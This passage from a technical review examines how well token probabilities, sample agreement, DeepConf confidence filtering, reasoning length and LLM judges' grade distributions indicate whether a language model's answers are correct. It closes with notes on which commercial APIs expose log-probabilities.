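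No increasing function of the original score could have done this. Suppose that with the answer hidden, a right answer has log-odds of 2 and a wrong one has log-odds of 0. If mentions in the reasoning add 5 to the right answer's log-odds and 8 to the wrong one's, the totals are 7 and 8, and the wrong answer ranks higher. An increasing function would preserve that order, and the total alone does not show how much the mentions added. Hiding the mentions gives a new measurement for each question without their contribution.

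The method helped much less with mathematics. On MathVista, hiding the answer raised the ratio from 0.115 to 0.200, far below the 0.522 for direct answers, and hiding random tokens lowered it to −0.032. Reasoning that contains "6 × 4" makes 24 predictable even if 24 never appears, and hiding numbers can remove steps that the model needs. Masking also requires a model that returns probabilities for text supplied by the user, which many commercial services do not offer.

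### Agreement among samples

In the area example, ten separate runs would give the answer 24 about six times. The share of samples that give the most common answer estimates $P(a \mid x)$, which includes the uncertainty over what the model writes. With ten samples and a true share of 0.6, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.15. The table shows how well agreement among ten samples ranked Qwen3-VL-8B's answers.

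| Dataset | Direct answer | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| MathVista | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Agreement improved most on MathVista, where the reasoning-trained model's answer probability had become almost useless. Prompted reasoning improved agreement for all four models on every dataset except pet breeds, where it made agreement worse for all four. Welch and colleagues' description of agreement as robust therefore fits only three of their four datasets.

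Sampling takes a lot of compute when the reasoning is long. The reasoning-trained model wrote an average of 1,373 reasoning tokens per MathVista problem, so ten samples require nearly 14,000. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* reports that fewer samples are needed when agreement among them is averaged with the model's stated confidence. On mathematics, this combination reached an AUROC of 0.842 with two samples. With eight samples, agreement alone reached 0.794 and stated confidence alone reached 0.814.

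Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about agreement. He tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, text-only models with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. Agreement among eight samples had a slightly higher AUROC with the mode off. For the 8B model, the AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.952 with the mode off and 0.918 with it on. On four other benchmarks combined, it was 0.869 and 0.805, respectively.

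The two studies make different comparisons, however. Althoubi's models wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem even with the reasoning mode off, and about 6,300 with it on. Welch and colleagues compared reasoning with answers of a few tokens. Both results could be correct if some reasoning makes agreement more informative and much longer reasoning makes it slightly less so. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* also reports weaker agreement after long reasoning than after short, in a test of gpt-oss-20b.

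Althoubi offers an explanation for the decline. He calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If $n_a$ of a problem's $n$ wrong samples give the answer $a$, this chance is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Turning reasoning on raised the average in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark, for example from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8B model on MATH-500. When wrong answers coincide more often, high agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

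Agreement among samples can also be misleading when a model usually gets a problem wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), two small models answered 198 hard science problems. Taking the most common answer lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for the other. According to Althoubi, samples that disagreed with the majority favored their answer by a median margin of 20.5 nats, as strongly as the majority samples favored theirs. In 32-bit arithmetic, a margin that large rounds the probability to 1, so the answer probability could not have shown which samples were outvoted.

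### Tests on text-only models

Reasoning also makes answer probabilities a weaker sign of correctness in text-only models, though some tests found a smaller loss. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained on a larger model's written reasoning.

| Exam | Accuracy, direct → reasoning | AUROC, direct → reasoning |
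|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 67% → 88% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| CommonsenseQA | 59% → 72% | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| MMLU | 55% → 77% | 0.72 → 0.64 |

Lucky guesses cannot explain the fall in AUROC, because they become rarer as accuracy rises. The highest possible AUROC on MMLU, calculated with the formula for guessing on four-option questions, rose from about 0.86 to 0.95. The scores still contained useful information after reasoning, unlike those of the reasoning-trained vision model on MathVista. Prompted reasoning lowered the AUROC of Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model, by 0.04 to 0.09 on the same exams.

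Amit and colleagues found a similar pattern in longer answers, such as matrix products and the output of computer programs. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models of the same design and size. The reasoning models' AUROC was 23.3% lower in relative terms, while the share of correct output was 78.2% higher and ECE improved by 60.8%. Using a statistical analysis, they attributed the better ECE to higher accuracy and found no significant further effect of reasoning.

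The evidence on calibration is more mixed. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, compared direct and reasoned answers from seven chat models on MMLU. Reasoning worsened ECE for five of them but improved it for GPT-4o, from 0.13 to 0.11, and for GPT-4o-mini. On questions where reasoning did not change the answer, ECE worsened for all seven, including GPT-4o (0.07 to 0.09). Accuracy on those questions is unchanged, so the change in ECE must come from the probabilities. Better answers therefore best explain the two GPT models' improvements on the full exam. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) also reports that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply.

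Fu and colleagues emphasise that confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. This can happen without the ranking getting worse, because confidence in right answers starts closer to 1 and has less room to rise. For example, adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.9 to 0.985 and one of 0.6 to 0.917. The lower probability rises almost four times as much, but the order stays the same. Cheng and colleagues' AUROCs are better evidence that reasoning damages the ranking.

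Althoubi makes a stronger claim, that a higher answer log-probability predicts a wrong answer when Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode is on. He fitted a linear formula to predict correctness from six signals, including agreement. The answer's log-probability had a weight of 0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. But a signal that overlaps with others can get a negative weight even if it is higher for right answers. The fit also used MATH-500, where the model with reasoning was right 96% of the time. The 32B model's weight was negative in both modes. These weights suggest that the log-probability added little to the other signals, but they do not show that it was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

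### Scoring the answer before the reasoning

One way to avoid the problem is to measure confidence before the model reasons, which takes only a short extra run. On pet breeds, this would not reduce accuracy, because Qwen3-VL-8B's direct answers were more accurate than its reasoned ones. The direct answers were also easier to rank by likely correctness.

The drawback of measuring confidence before the reasoning is that reasoning often changes the answer. Suppose a model answering without reasoning would give 18 with probability 0.7 and 24 with probability 0.1, and its reasoning then correctly arrives at 24. The 0.7 measures confidence in 18, which is no longer the model's answer. Using the 0.1 instead would give 24 a low score because the reasoning corrected a mistake.

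Such corrections are common on the problems where reasoning is most useful. On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model was 16.7 percentage points more accurate than the model answering directly, so at least a sixth of the answers must have changed from wrong to right. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy was 22.5% with its reasoning mode off and 76.3% with it on. Confidence measured before the reasoning may still indicate which questions are hard, but it cannot show whether the reasoning led to a correct answer.

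Agreement between the direct and reasoned answers could also be a useful signal. A recalibration model could combine it with the direct probability of the final answer, using labelled questions to set the weight of each. Welch and colleagues did not test this combination.

Confidence measured partway through the reasoning, before the jump, may also describe the wrong answer. In Scalena and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-20b often favoured an answer that it later abandoned, giving that answer an average probability of 0.69. After the jump, the score mostly reflects the model's commitment to the answer it has reached.

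## Choosing among sampled solutions by token confidence

When a model reasons in writing before answering, the probability of its final answer mostly reflects the conclusion it has already reached. But the reasoning contains thousands of tokens, and their log-probabilities may help to choose among several attempts at the same question. The usual method is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which picks the most common answer. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes DeepConf, which discards the attempts with the lowest token confidence and takes a vote among the rest.

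### How DeepConf scores an attempt

At each position $t$, DeepConf takes the $k$ most probable next tokens and averages their negative log-probabilities:

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_t(j)$$

A higher score means the model is more sure of the next token. With $k = 3$, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.005 give a score of 3.31, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.24. When one token takes nearly all the probability, the others have very negative logarithms, which raise the score. The score therefore depends mainly on the tokens the model was unlikely to write, and can still vary when the top probability rounds to 1.

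The method then averages $C_t$ over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest average as the attempt's score. The idea is that one very uncertain stretch can ruin a solution, and an average over the whole attempt could hide it. Another version uses the average over the last 2,048 tokens as the score.

In a weighted vote, each attempt adds its score to the total for its answer. With filtering, only the highest-scoring attempts vote, usually the top 10% or 90%. DeepConf can also save computation by stopping an attempt as soon as a window's confidence falls below a threshold, which it sets from 16 complete attempts at the same problem.

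### Gains over majority voting

Fu, Wang and colleagues tested five open reasoning models on four mathematics competitions, and three of the models also on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They generated 4,096 attempts at each problem and ran 64 votes, each on 512 attempts drawn from that pool. The table shows each model's published accuracy, averaged over the tests it took.

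| Model | Majority vote | Weighted by lowest window | Top 10% by lowest window | Top 10% by last 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 80.9% | 80.9% | 85.0% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.8% | 78.9% | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.1% | 91.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

Weighting solutions by confidence without discarding any barely changed accuracy. Keeping only the 10% of solutions with the highest confidence in their least confident window of tokens raised average accuracy across all 23 combinations of model and test from 83.0% to 84.4%, but most of this gain came from DeepSeek-8B.

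Individual results varied much more. On the HMMT 2025 competition, this filter raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%. On AIME 2025, it lowered Qwen3-8B's from 82.6% to 77.9%. Fu, Wang and colleagues attribute such losses to problems on which a model is confident in a wrong answer. With confidence measured over the last 2,048 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 97.0% for plain majority voting and an average of 91.8% for a single attempt.

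AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so DeepSeek-8B's rise from 86.7% to 93.3% amounts to solving two more. Repeating the draw of attempts 64 times makes the result depend less on which attempts happen to be included in the vote, but it cannot make up for the small number of problems.

The version that stops weak attempts early used 84.7% fewer tokens than majority voting for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, with slightly higher accuracy. However, it also stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the vote, a rule that could save tokens without any confidence score. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, stopping weak attempts alone saved 30% of the tokens, and adding the 95% rule raised the saving to 67%.

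### Comparing attempts at one question

A score that separates easy questions from hard ones may still be useless for comparing attempts at the same question, in which case it cannot improve a vote among them. Suppose four of ten attempts at a hard question are right, the other six share a wrong answer, and all ten have the same low score. The weighted vote is still six to four for the wrong answer, and filtering by this score is the same as choosing attempts at random.

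Even a score that ranks attempts perfectly may not change the result of a weighted vote. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five attempts give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while the only right attempt scores 2. The wrong answer wins four to two. Keeping only the highest-scoring attempt would give the right answer, which may be why filtering had more effect than weighting in the DeepConf tests.

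Taubenfeld and colleagues proposed a direct measure of what voting needs, called within-question discrimination. It takes every pair of one right and one wrong attempt at the same question, and counts how often the right one has the higher score:

$$\mathrm{WQD} = \frac{\sum_q \#\{(r, w) : c(r) > c(w)\}}{\sum_q R_q W_q}$$

Here $c$ is the score, and question $q$ has $R_q$ right attempts $r$ and $W_q$ wrong attempts $w$. They tested four sources of confidence with nine chat models on four benchmarks. Before voting, they passed the scores through a softmax with a fitted temperature. A very high temperature gives a plain majority vote, and a temperature near zero picks the most confident attempt.

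| Source of confidence | ECE | Within-question discrimination | Attempts saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states a number up to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Average token probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of "1" when asked for 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The ECE figures were measured after temperature scaling. The last column compares the ten attempts used in a weighted vote with the number that majority voting needed to reach the same accuracy. The best-calibrated source was the least useful for choosing among attempts, while ranking the four sources by within-question discrimination correctly gave their order of usefulness.

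Even the best confidence source was only modestly good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and with ten attempts it raised accuracy over majority voting by just 1.1% in relative terms. The saving in attempts is much larger because majority voting improves slowly as attempts are added. It needed 18.6 attempts on average to reach the same accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues found the same gap in five reasoning models. All four of their token-certainty scores separated questions better than they separated attempts at the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the scores were close to chance at separating attempts at the same question, which is consistent with DeepConf not improving its results.

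They also found that information about a question's difficulty appears early in an attempt, while the weaker information about correctness is concentrated near the end. They therefore used early certainty to decide how many attempts to make and late certainty to weight the votes. This reached 79.54% accuracy with 17.6% of the tokens used by majority voting over 256 attempts, which reached 78.71%. The reduction in tokens came from the early scores, and the benefit of weighting depended on the model.

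### Length as a rival explanation

Wrong attempts tend to be longer than right ones. On four benchmarks in *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong attempt was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, although the distributions overlapped heavily. A confidence score that falls as an attempt gets longer could therefore predict correctness even if it measured only length.

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested the length of a model's reasoning as a confidence score, treating shorter reasoning as more confident. For the reasoning model OpenThinker2-32B, length had an average AUROC of 0.728 over ten datasets. The probability of the whole response did only slightly better, at 0.744, and requires access to log-probabilities.

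These AUROCs compare answers to different questions, so length may partly measure difficulty. To check this, Devic and colleagues sorted 10,000 mathematics questions into difficulty levels and found that length still predicted correctness within each level. But questions in the same level can differ in difficulty for a particular model, so this is a weaker control than comparing attempts at a single question.

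Another possible cause is that GRPO divides the training signal for each response by its length, which penalises long wrong responses less per token. Devic and colleagues trained a 7B model with and without this division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with the division and to 0.591 without it, so the division does not explain the effect.

Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes informative through reasoning training. Althoubi disagrees because, on MATH-500, length predicted correctness about equally well for four reasoning models (average AUROC 0.872) and four models with reasoning absent or switched off (0.878). He suggests that question format matters more, since length varies little on the knowledge and multiple-choice questions that Devic and colleagues used. He also found that counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted correctness for Qwen3-8B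 with an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 when he controlled for length.

Extra length does not seem to cause the errors. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252 for Qwen3-4B, but the correlation shrank to about zero among attempts that followed the same plan. Long attempts are more often wrong because the model tends to write more when it has trouble solving the problem.

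### An audit of 8,000 attempts

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested whether DeepConf's score adds any information about correctness beyond length. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters made 16 attempts at each of 200 problems from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K. The AUROCs below compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem, so they include only the 31 MATH-500 and 96 GSM8K problems that had both. They also exclude attempts that reached the 8,192-token limit without an answer.

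| Score used to rank attempts | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line predicting the confidence score from the logarithm of length within each problem, then ranked the attempts by their residuals. The result was close to chance on both benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval is wide for MATH-500 (0.372 to 0.607) and narrower for GSM8K (0.463 to 0.575), so the score may still carry a small amount of information beyond length.

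Taking a minimum contributes to this dependence on length because a longer attempt has more windows, and each added window can lower the minimum but never raise it. Suppose the average confidence in separate windows varies randomly around 15 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected minimum is then 15.0 for one window, 14.7 for two, 14.5 for four and 14.3 for eight, even though the reasoning is equally good throughout.

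The size of this effect depends on how slowly confidence changes. If confidence varied independently from token to token, averaging 2,048 values would shrink the variation by a factor of about 45, and the minimum would barely fall. In the audit, confidence mostly drifted slowly, so much of the variation remained after averaging.

Mallappa tested this explanation within single attempts of at least 6,144 tokens. When the score covered the first 6,144 tokens instead of the first 2,048, the minimum was lower by 0.74 on MATH-500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Shuffling the tokens, which removes the slow drift but keeps the values, reduced the drop to 0.15. A randomised signal with the same mix of slow and fast changes dropped by 1.10 on MATH-500 and 0.75 on GSM8K, so slow drift alone could produce a drop at least as large as the observed one.

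This mechanism explains MATH-500 better than GSM8K. Among correct attempts on MATH-500, confidence in the lowest window had a correlation of −0.50 with length, compared with −0.08 for average confidence. On GSM8K, 75% of the answered attempts were shorter than one window, so their score was their average confidence. Their average also fell with length, and taking a minimum cannot have caused that.

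Wrong attempts had more rapid token-to-token changes in confidence. After the effect of length was removed, a detector trained on such patterns still had an AUROC of 0.601 on GSM8K, but only 0.509 on MATH-500. None of the scores consistently improved the vote.

### Larger models and harder problems

The audit's voting results are weaker evidence against DeepConf than its AUROCs. On MATH-500, majority voting was right on 92.0% of problems, and at least one of the 16 attempts was right on 92.5%, so perfect selection could have gained only one problem. GSM8K left more room for improvement, with 91.0% accuracy for majority voting and 98.0% for perfect selection. Filtering attempts on GSM8K gave accuracies between 87.7% and 93.3%, depending on the score and the share of attempts kept.

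The two studies also used DeepConf under very different conditions. Keeping 10% of 512 attempts leaves about 51 votes, while keeping 10% of 16 leaves one or two. DeepSeek-8B generated about 23,000 tokens per attempt on AIME 2024, compared with an average of 3,761 in the audit's MATH-500 run. Mallappa accepts that the results do not show that filtering fails for larger models on harder problems.

But the DeepConf results do not show that confidence contains information beyond length either, because they compare confidence filtering to majority voting and other confidence scores, not to keeping the shortest attempts. Length could matter on these problems too. In *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), discarding attempts longer than about 10,000 to 12,000 words was already a strong filter on AIME problems, although much stricter limits made results worse.

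DeepSeek-8B reached 86.2% accuracy when the top 10% of attempts were kept by average confidence over the whole attempt, compared with 85.0% when they were kept by their lowest-confidence window. The effect of taking a minimum is therefore probably not the main source of the model's gains. Average confidence may still depend on length in other ways, as it did on GSM8K. Filtering the existing pool of 4,096 attempts per problem by length would test this directly.

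Other studies have found little benefit from confidence-weighted voting. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark with eight attempts per problem, and weighted voting was not significantly better than majority voting in any of them. He did not test filtering. For agents that carry out tasks on websites, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports that on WebArena-Lite the best version of DeepConf scored 43.8% and majority voting scored 43.2%.

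A more flexible method may recover more information about correctness from the token scores. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a solution was correct from its sequence of confidence values. The solutions came from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as in the audit. Weighting votes by the network's predictions beat majority voting on several benchmarks, but training required labelled attempts at 600 questions from each benchmark.

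Generating more text may also help separate right attempts from wrong ones. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* describes an experiment by Iwase and colleagues, who cut attempts short and had the model regenerate the rest. Right attempts led back to their original answer more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and within-question AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

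## Language models that grade other texts

Another way to choose among solutions is to have a model read each one and grade it. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge, and also use it for essays, chat responses and other texts that no program can check. The model may output only a number from 1 to 5, or a "yes" or "no", but it also assigns probabilities to the answers it did not choose.

### Separating texts with the same top grade

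Suppose a grader gives two essays these probabilities:

| | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Top grade | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.30 |
| Essay B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.70 |

The mean weights each grade $k$ by its probability, $\sum_k k\,P(k)$. Both essays get a 4, but their means show that the grader leans towards a 5 for A and a 3 for B.

Overconfidence makes this difference smaller. If post-training multiplied every gap between log-probabilities by five, both essays would get a 4 with a probability of 0.94, and their means would be 4.06 and 3.94. The order stays the same here, but it can also reverse. An essay with probabilities of 0.55 for a 4, 0.30 for a 5 and 0.15 for a 1 has a mean of 3.85, so it ranks below an essay that is almost certain to get a 4. The same distortion raises its mean to 4.04, because it reduces the probability of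 a 1 by a larger factor than the probability of a 5.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean grade with the most probable grade on pairs of chat responses. They used 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which all the human raters agreed. The graders were GPT-4o, two small chat models, and Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained for grading. A grader scored 1 for preferring the better response and 0.5 for a tie.

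The mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. These covered four graders, three ways of asking, five sets of pairs (MT-Bench and four parts of RewardBench), and prompts with and without reasoning. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when models graded one response at a time on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Grader | Top grade, with reasoning | Mean, with reasoning | Top grade, no reasoning | Mean, no reasoning |
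|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Most of the gain comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o gave both responses the same most probable grade in 17% of pairs, and Llama did so in 35%. On those pairs, the mean grade picked the better response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, where a tie would have counted as half correct. Breaking these ties adds about 3.7 and 6.7 percentage points to their accuracy, out of total gains of 4.0 and 7.1. Even on a finer scale, with grades from 1 to 99, the most probable grades tied in 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama.

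In 40 of the 120 comparisons, the grader saw both responses and named the better one. The mean's advantage had a different cause here, which was averaging before deciding on a winner. Graders often favour a response because of its position, so Wang, Zhang and Choi asked about each pair in both orders. They then combined the two verdicts for the top-grade method and the two probabilities for the mean. Suppose a grader prefers response A with a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The verdicts conflict, so the top-grade method gives a tie, but the average probability is 0.675, so the mean picks A. With only two possible verdicts, choosing the more probable one after averaging gives the same winner as the mean.

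A model can also compare texts directly, and the results often conflict with its grades. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) counted a conflict when the lower-graded response won or tied a direct comparison, or when one of two equally graded responses won. With Llama 3.1 70B and grades from 1 to 5, 23.3% of pairs conflicted. Using the mean grade reduced this to 17.1%, and their full method, which also asks for grades on a 100-point scale, to 14.9%. Some of this improvement must come from breaking ties, since two means are rarely identical.

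### How reasoning narrows the grades

Writing an explanation before the grade concentrates a model's probability on one grade, as written reasoning does with other kinds of answers. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades averaged 0.82 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.31 with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.81 to 0.48. The mean is then close to the most probable grade, so it adds little information.

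Models gave better results without reasoning first in 30 of 40 comparisons that asked for numerical grades and used the mean of the grade distribution. When they graded one response at a time on RewardBench, omitting the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 with the most probable grade. Reasoning therefore seems to lower accuracy mostly by narrowing the spread of probability across grades, rather than by making the grading worse.

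The result does not extend to every kind of grading. The smaller models usually needed the reasoning to name the better of two responses. Without it, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, below the 50% expected from guessing. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one reasoning prompt for each way of asking, with a single short explanation per grade. Averaging the means from several explanations might restore some of the lost spread, but they did not test this.

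### Yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics

A yes-or-no verdict carries less information than a grade because it has only two possible values. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open chat models solve problems from GSM8K and MATH, a larger set of competition problems, and then judge whether their own solutions were correct. They scored each solution by the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They also trained a probe on the model's activations at the point where it gives the verdict. The last three columns of the table are AUROCs.

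| Model and problems | Wrong solutions | Verdict alone | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 |

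The AUROC of a bare verdict is the average of the share of right solutions the model approves and the share of wrong ones it rejects. Llama's 0.545 on GSM8K would result, for example, from approving 99% of the right solutions and rejecting only 10% of the wrong ones. Among the approved solutions, the probability of "yes" still tended to be lower for the wrong ones, and the bare verdict omits that difference.

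Most of these probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. The share was 96% for Gemma on GSM8K and at least 68% in every row. Exact ties were much less common, so the scores still ranked solutions well. However, these AUROCs compare solutions to different problems, so part of the signal may come from problem difficulty.

The probe had a higher AUROC in five of the six cases. Its advantage was clearest when only a few solutions could be checked. Reviewing the 5% of Gemma's GSM8K solutions with the lowest probe scores would find 48.7% of the errors, compared with 26.3% if the solutions were ranked by the probability of "yes". For Llama on MATH, the figures were only 10.1% and 8.0%, but about half the solutions were wrong, so reviewing 5% of them could find at most about 10.1% of the errors. Nearly all of the 5% that the probe scored lowest were therefore wrong.

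The comparison favours the probe because it learned from about 7,000 labelled solutions per model and set of problems, while the probability of "yes" needed none. When Gulati and Wunder trained the probe on one set of problems and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.27, and it did worse than the probability of "yes" in five of six tests. The change of problems may not be the only cause of the drop, because the numerical precision of the models and the limit on solution length also differed between the two sets.

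### When the rival token is missing

Many services return only the most probable tokens at each position. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gives a maximum of five, which the company later raised to 20. Such a limit can make two different scores look equal.

Suppose a service returns 20 tokens, and a grader gives "Yes" a probability of 0.98 for each of two solutions. In both lists, the other 19 tokens are openings such as "The" and "Based", the least probable has a probability of 0.0002, and "No" does not appear.

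| | Probability of "Yes" | Hidden probability of "No" | Score from the list | True log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 1 | 9.2 |
| Solution B | 0.98 | 0.0000001 | 1 | 16.1 |

The probability of "No" on A is a thousand times that on B, but a user who rescales the listed answers gets exactly 1 for both. Since "No" must be less probable than the last token on the list, the user can infer only that

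$$\log\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})} > \log\frac{0.98}{0.0002} \approx 8.5$$

for both solutions. Unlike rounding, this loss has nothing to do with how many digits the service returns.

Gulati and Wunder tested how much this matters by recalculating their scores from the 20 most probable tokens. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0001. The prompt asks for one of two verdicts, so both are usually near the top of the list. The result may not hold with a limit of five tokens, or for a model that concentrates more probability on one verdict than these three do.

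Long grading scales have a related problem, because a list of 20 tokens cannot include every grade on a scale from 1 to 99. The effect on the mean is small if the listed grades hold most of the probability. If they hold 99% of it, the missing 1% moves the mean by less than one point.

### How many labels a usable probability needs

About a hundred labelled examples may be enough to calibrate such scores reasonably well. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a grader built by their company, FuturixAI. It is a Qwen3.8-27B model with an added output layer trained to give probabilities for a list of options. They compared it with the original model, for which they used the ordinary token probabilities of the option letters. Both graders judged whether answers to mathematics, science, general-knowledge, instruction-following and programming questions were correct.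 The researchers gave each grader the options in two orders, averaged the results, and applied Platt scaling fitted on the same 100 labels. The last row is a calculated baseline.

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token probabilities | 0.709 | 0.059 | 0.222 |
| Added output layer | 0.809 | 0.058 | 0.184 |
| 0.47 for every answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.249 |

After recalibration, the two graders had almost the same expected calibration error (ECE). The token probabilities were usable and beat the constant forecast, but the added layer was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. More labels improved the added layer only slightly, and its Brier score with 1,600 labels was 0.179.

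Some of the missing information was present in the original model. Training a new output layer on its activations with 1,600 labels lowered the Brier score from 0.217 to 0.198. Like a probe, though, the new layer may have learned part of the task from the labels.

A hundred labels from one subject may not be enough to correct calibration in another. The researchers fitted a second correction on 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems and applied it to the other four subjects. The correction worsened the calibration of the token probabilities in all four, raising ECE on instruction following from 0.199 to 0.300. The added layer's calibration improved in all four, but its ECE on programming was still 0.142. Refitting with 100 labelled programming answers lowered that to 0.090.

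Agnihotri and Kapoor then used the scores as rewards to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics. They kept the correction fixed while the small model's answers changed. Over 25,600 answers, the ECE was 0.141 for token probabilities and 0.074 for the added layer, while the AUROCs were closer, at 0.943 and 0.956. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 75.5% with rewards from token probabilities and to 76.8% with rewards from the added layer, compared with 72.8% for random rewards. The difference between the two graders was not significant, and each result comes from a single training run.

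The correction failed when the researchers trained only on problems that the small model usually got wrong. The added layer gave its answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were right. It still separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89, so new labels from these problems might have fixed much of the error.

### Which services return log-probabilities

All these methods need log-probabilities, which the major commercial services often don't provide for their newer models. People who run an open model themselves can read every logit.

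OpenAI's older chat models are the easiest to use. GPT-4.1 returned log-probabilities in the puzzle-game study, and a developer shows a working request for GPT-4.1 nano in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI still listed GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in 2026. For the GPT-5 series, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." But in January 2026, a developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, except when the output had to follow a fixed format. These reports predate the GPT-6.2 models that OpenAI offered in November 2026, so they don't show whether the newer models return log-probabilities.

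Google has moved in the same direction. It introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that requests for them from the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro suddenly began failing with an error that the models did not support the feature. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from either newer model. Another developer in the first thread had lost access on Gemini 2.5 too, so even the older models may not be dependable.

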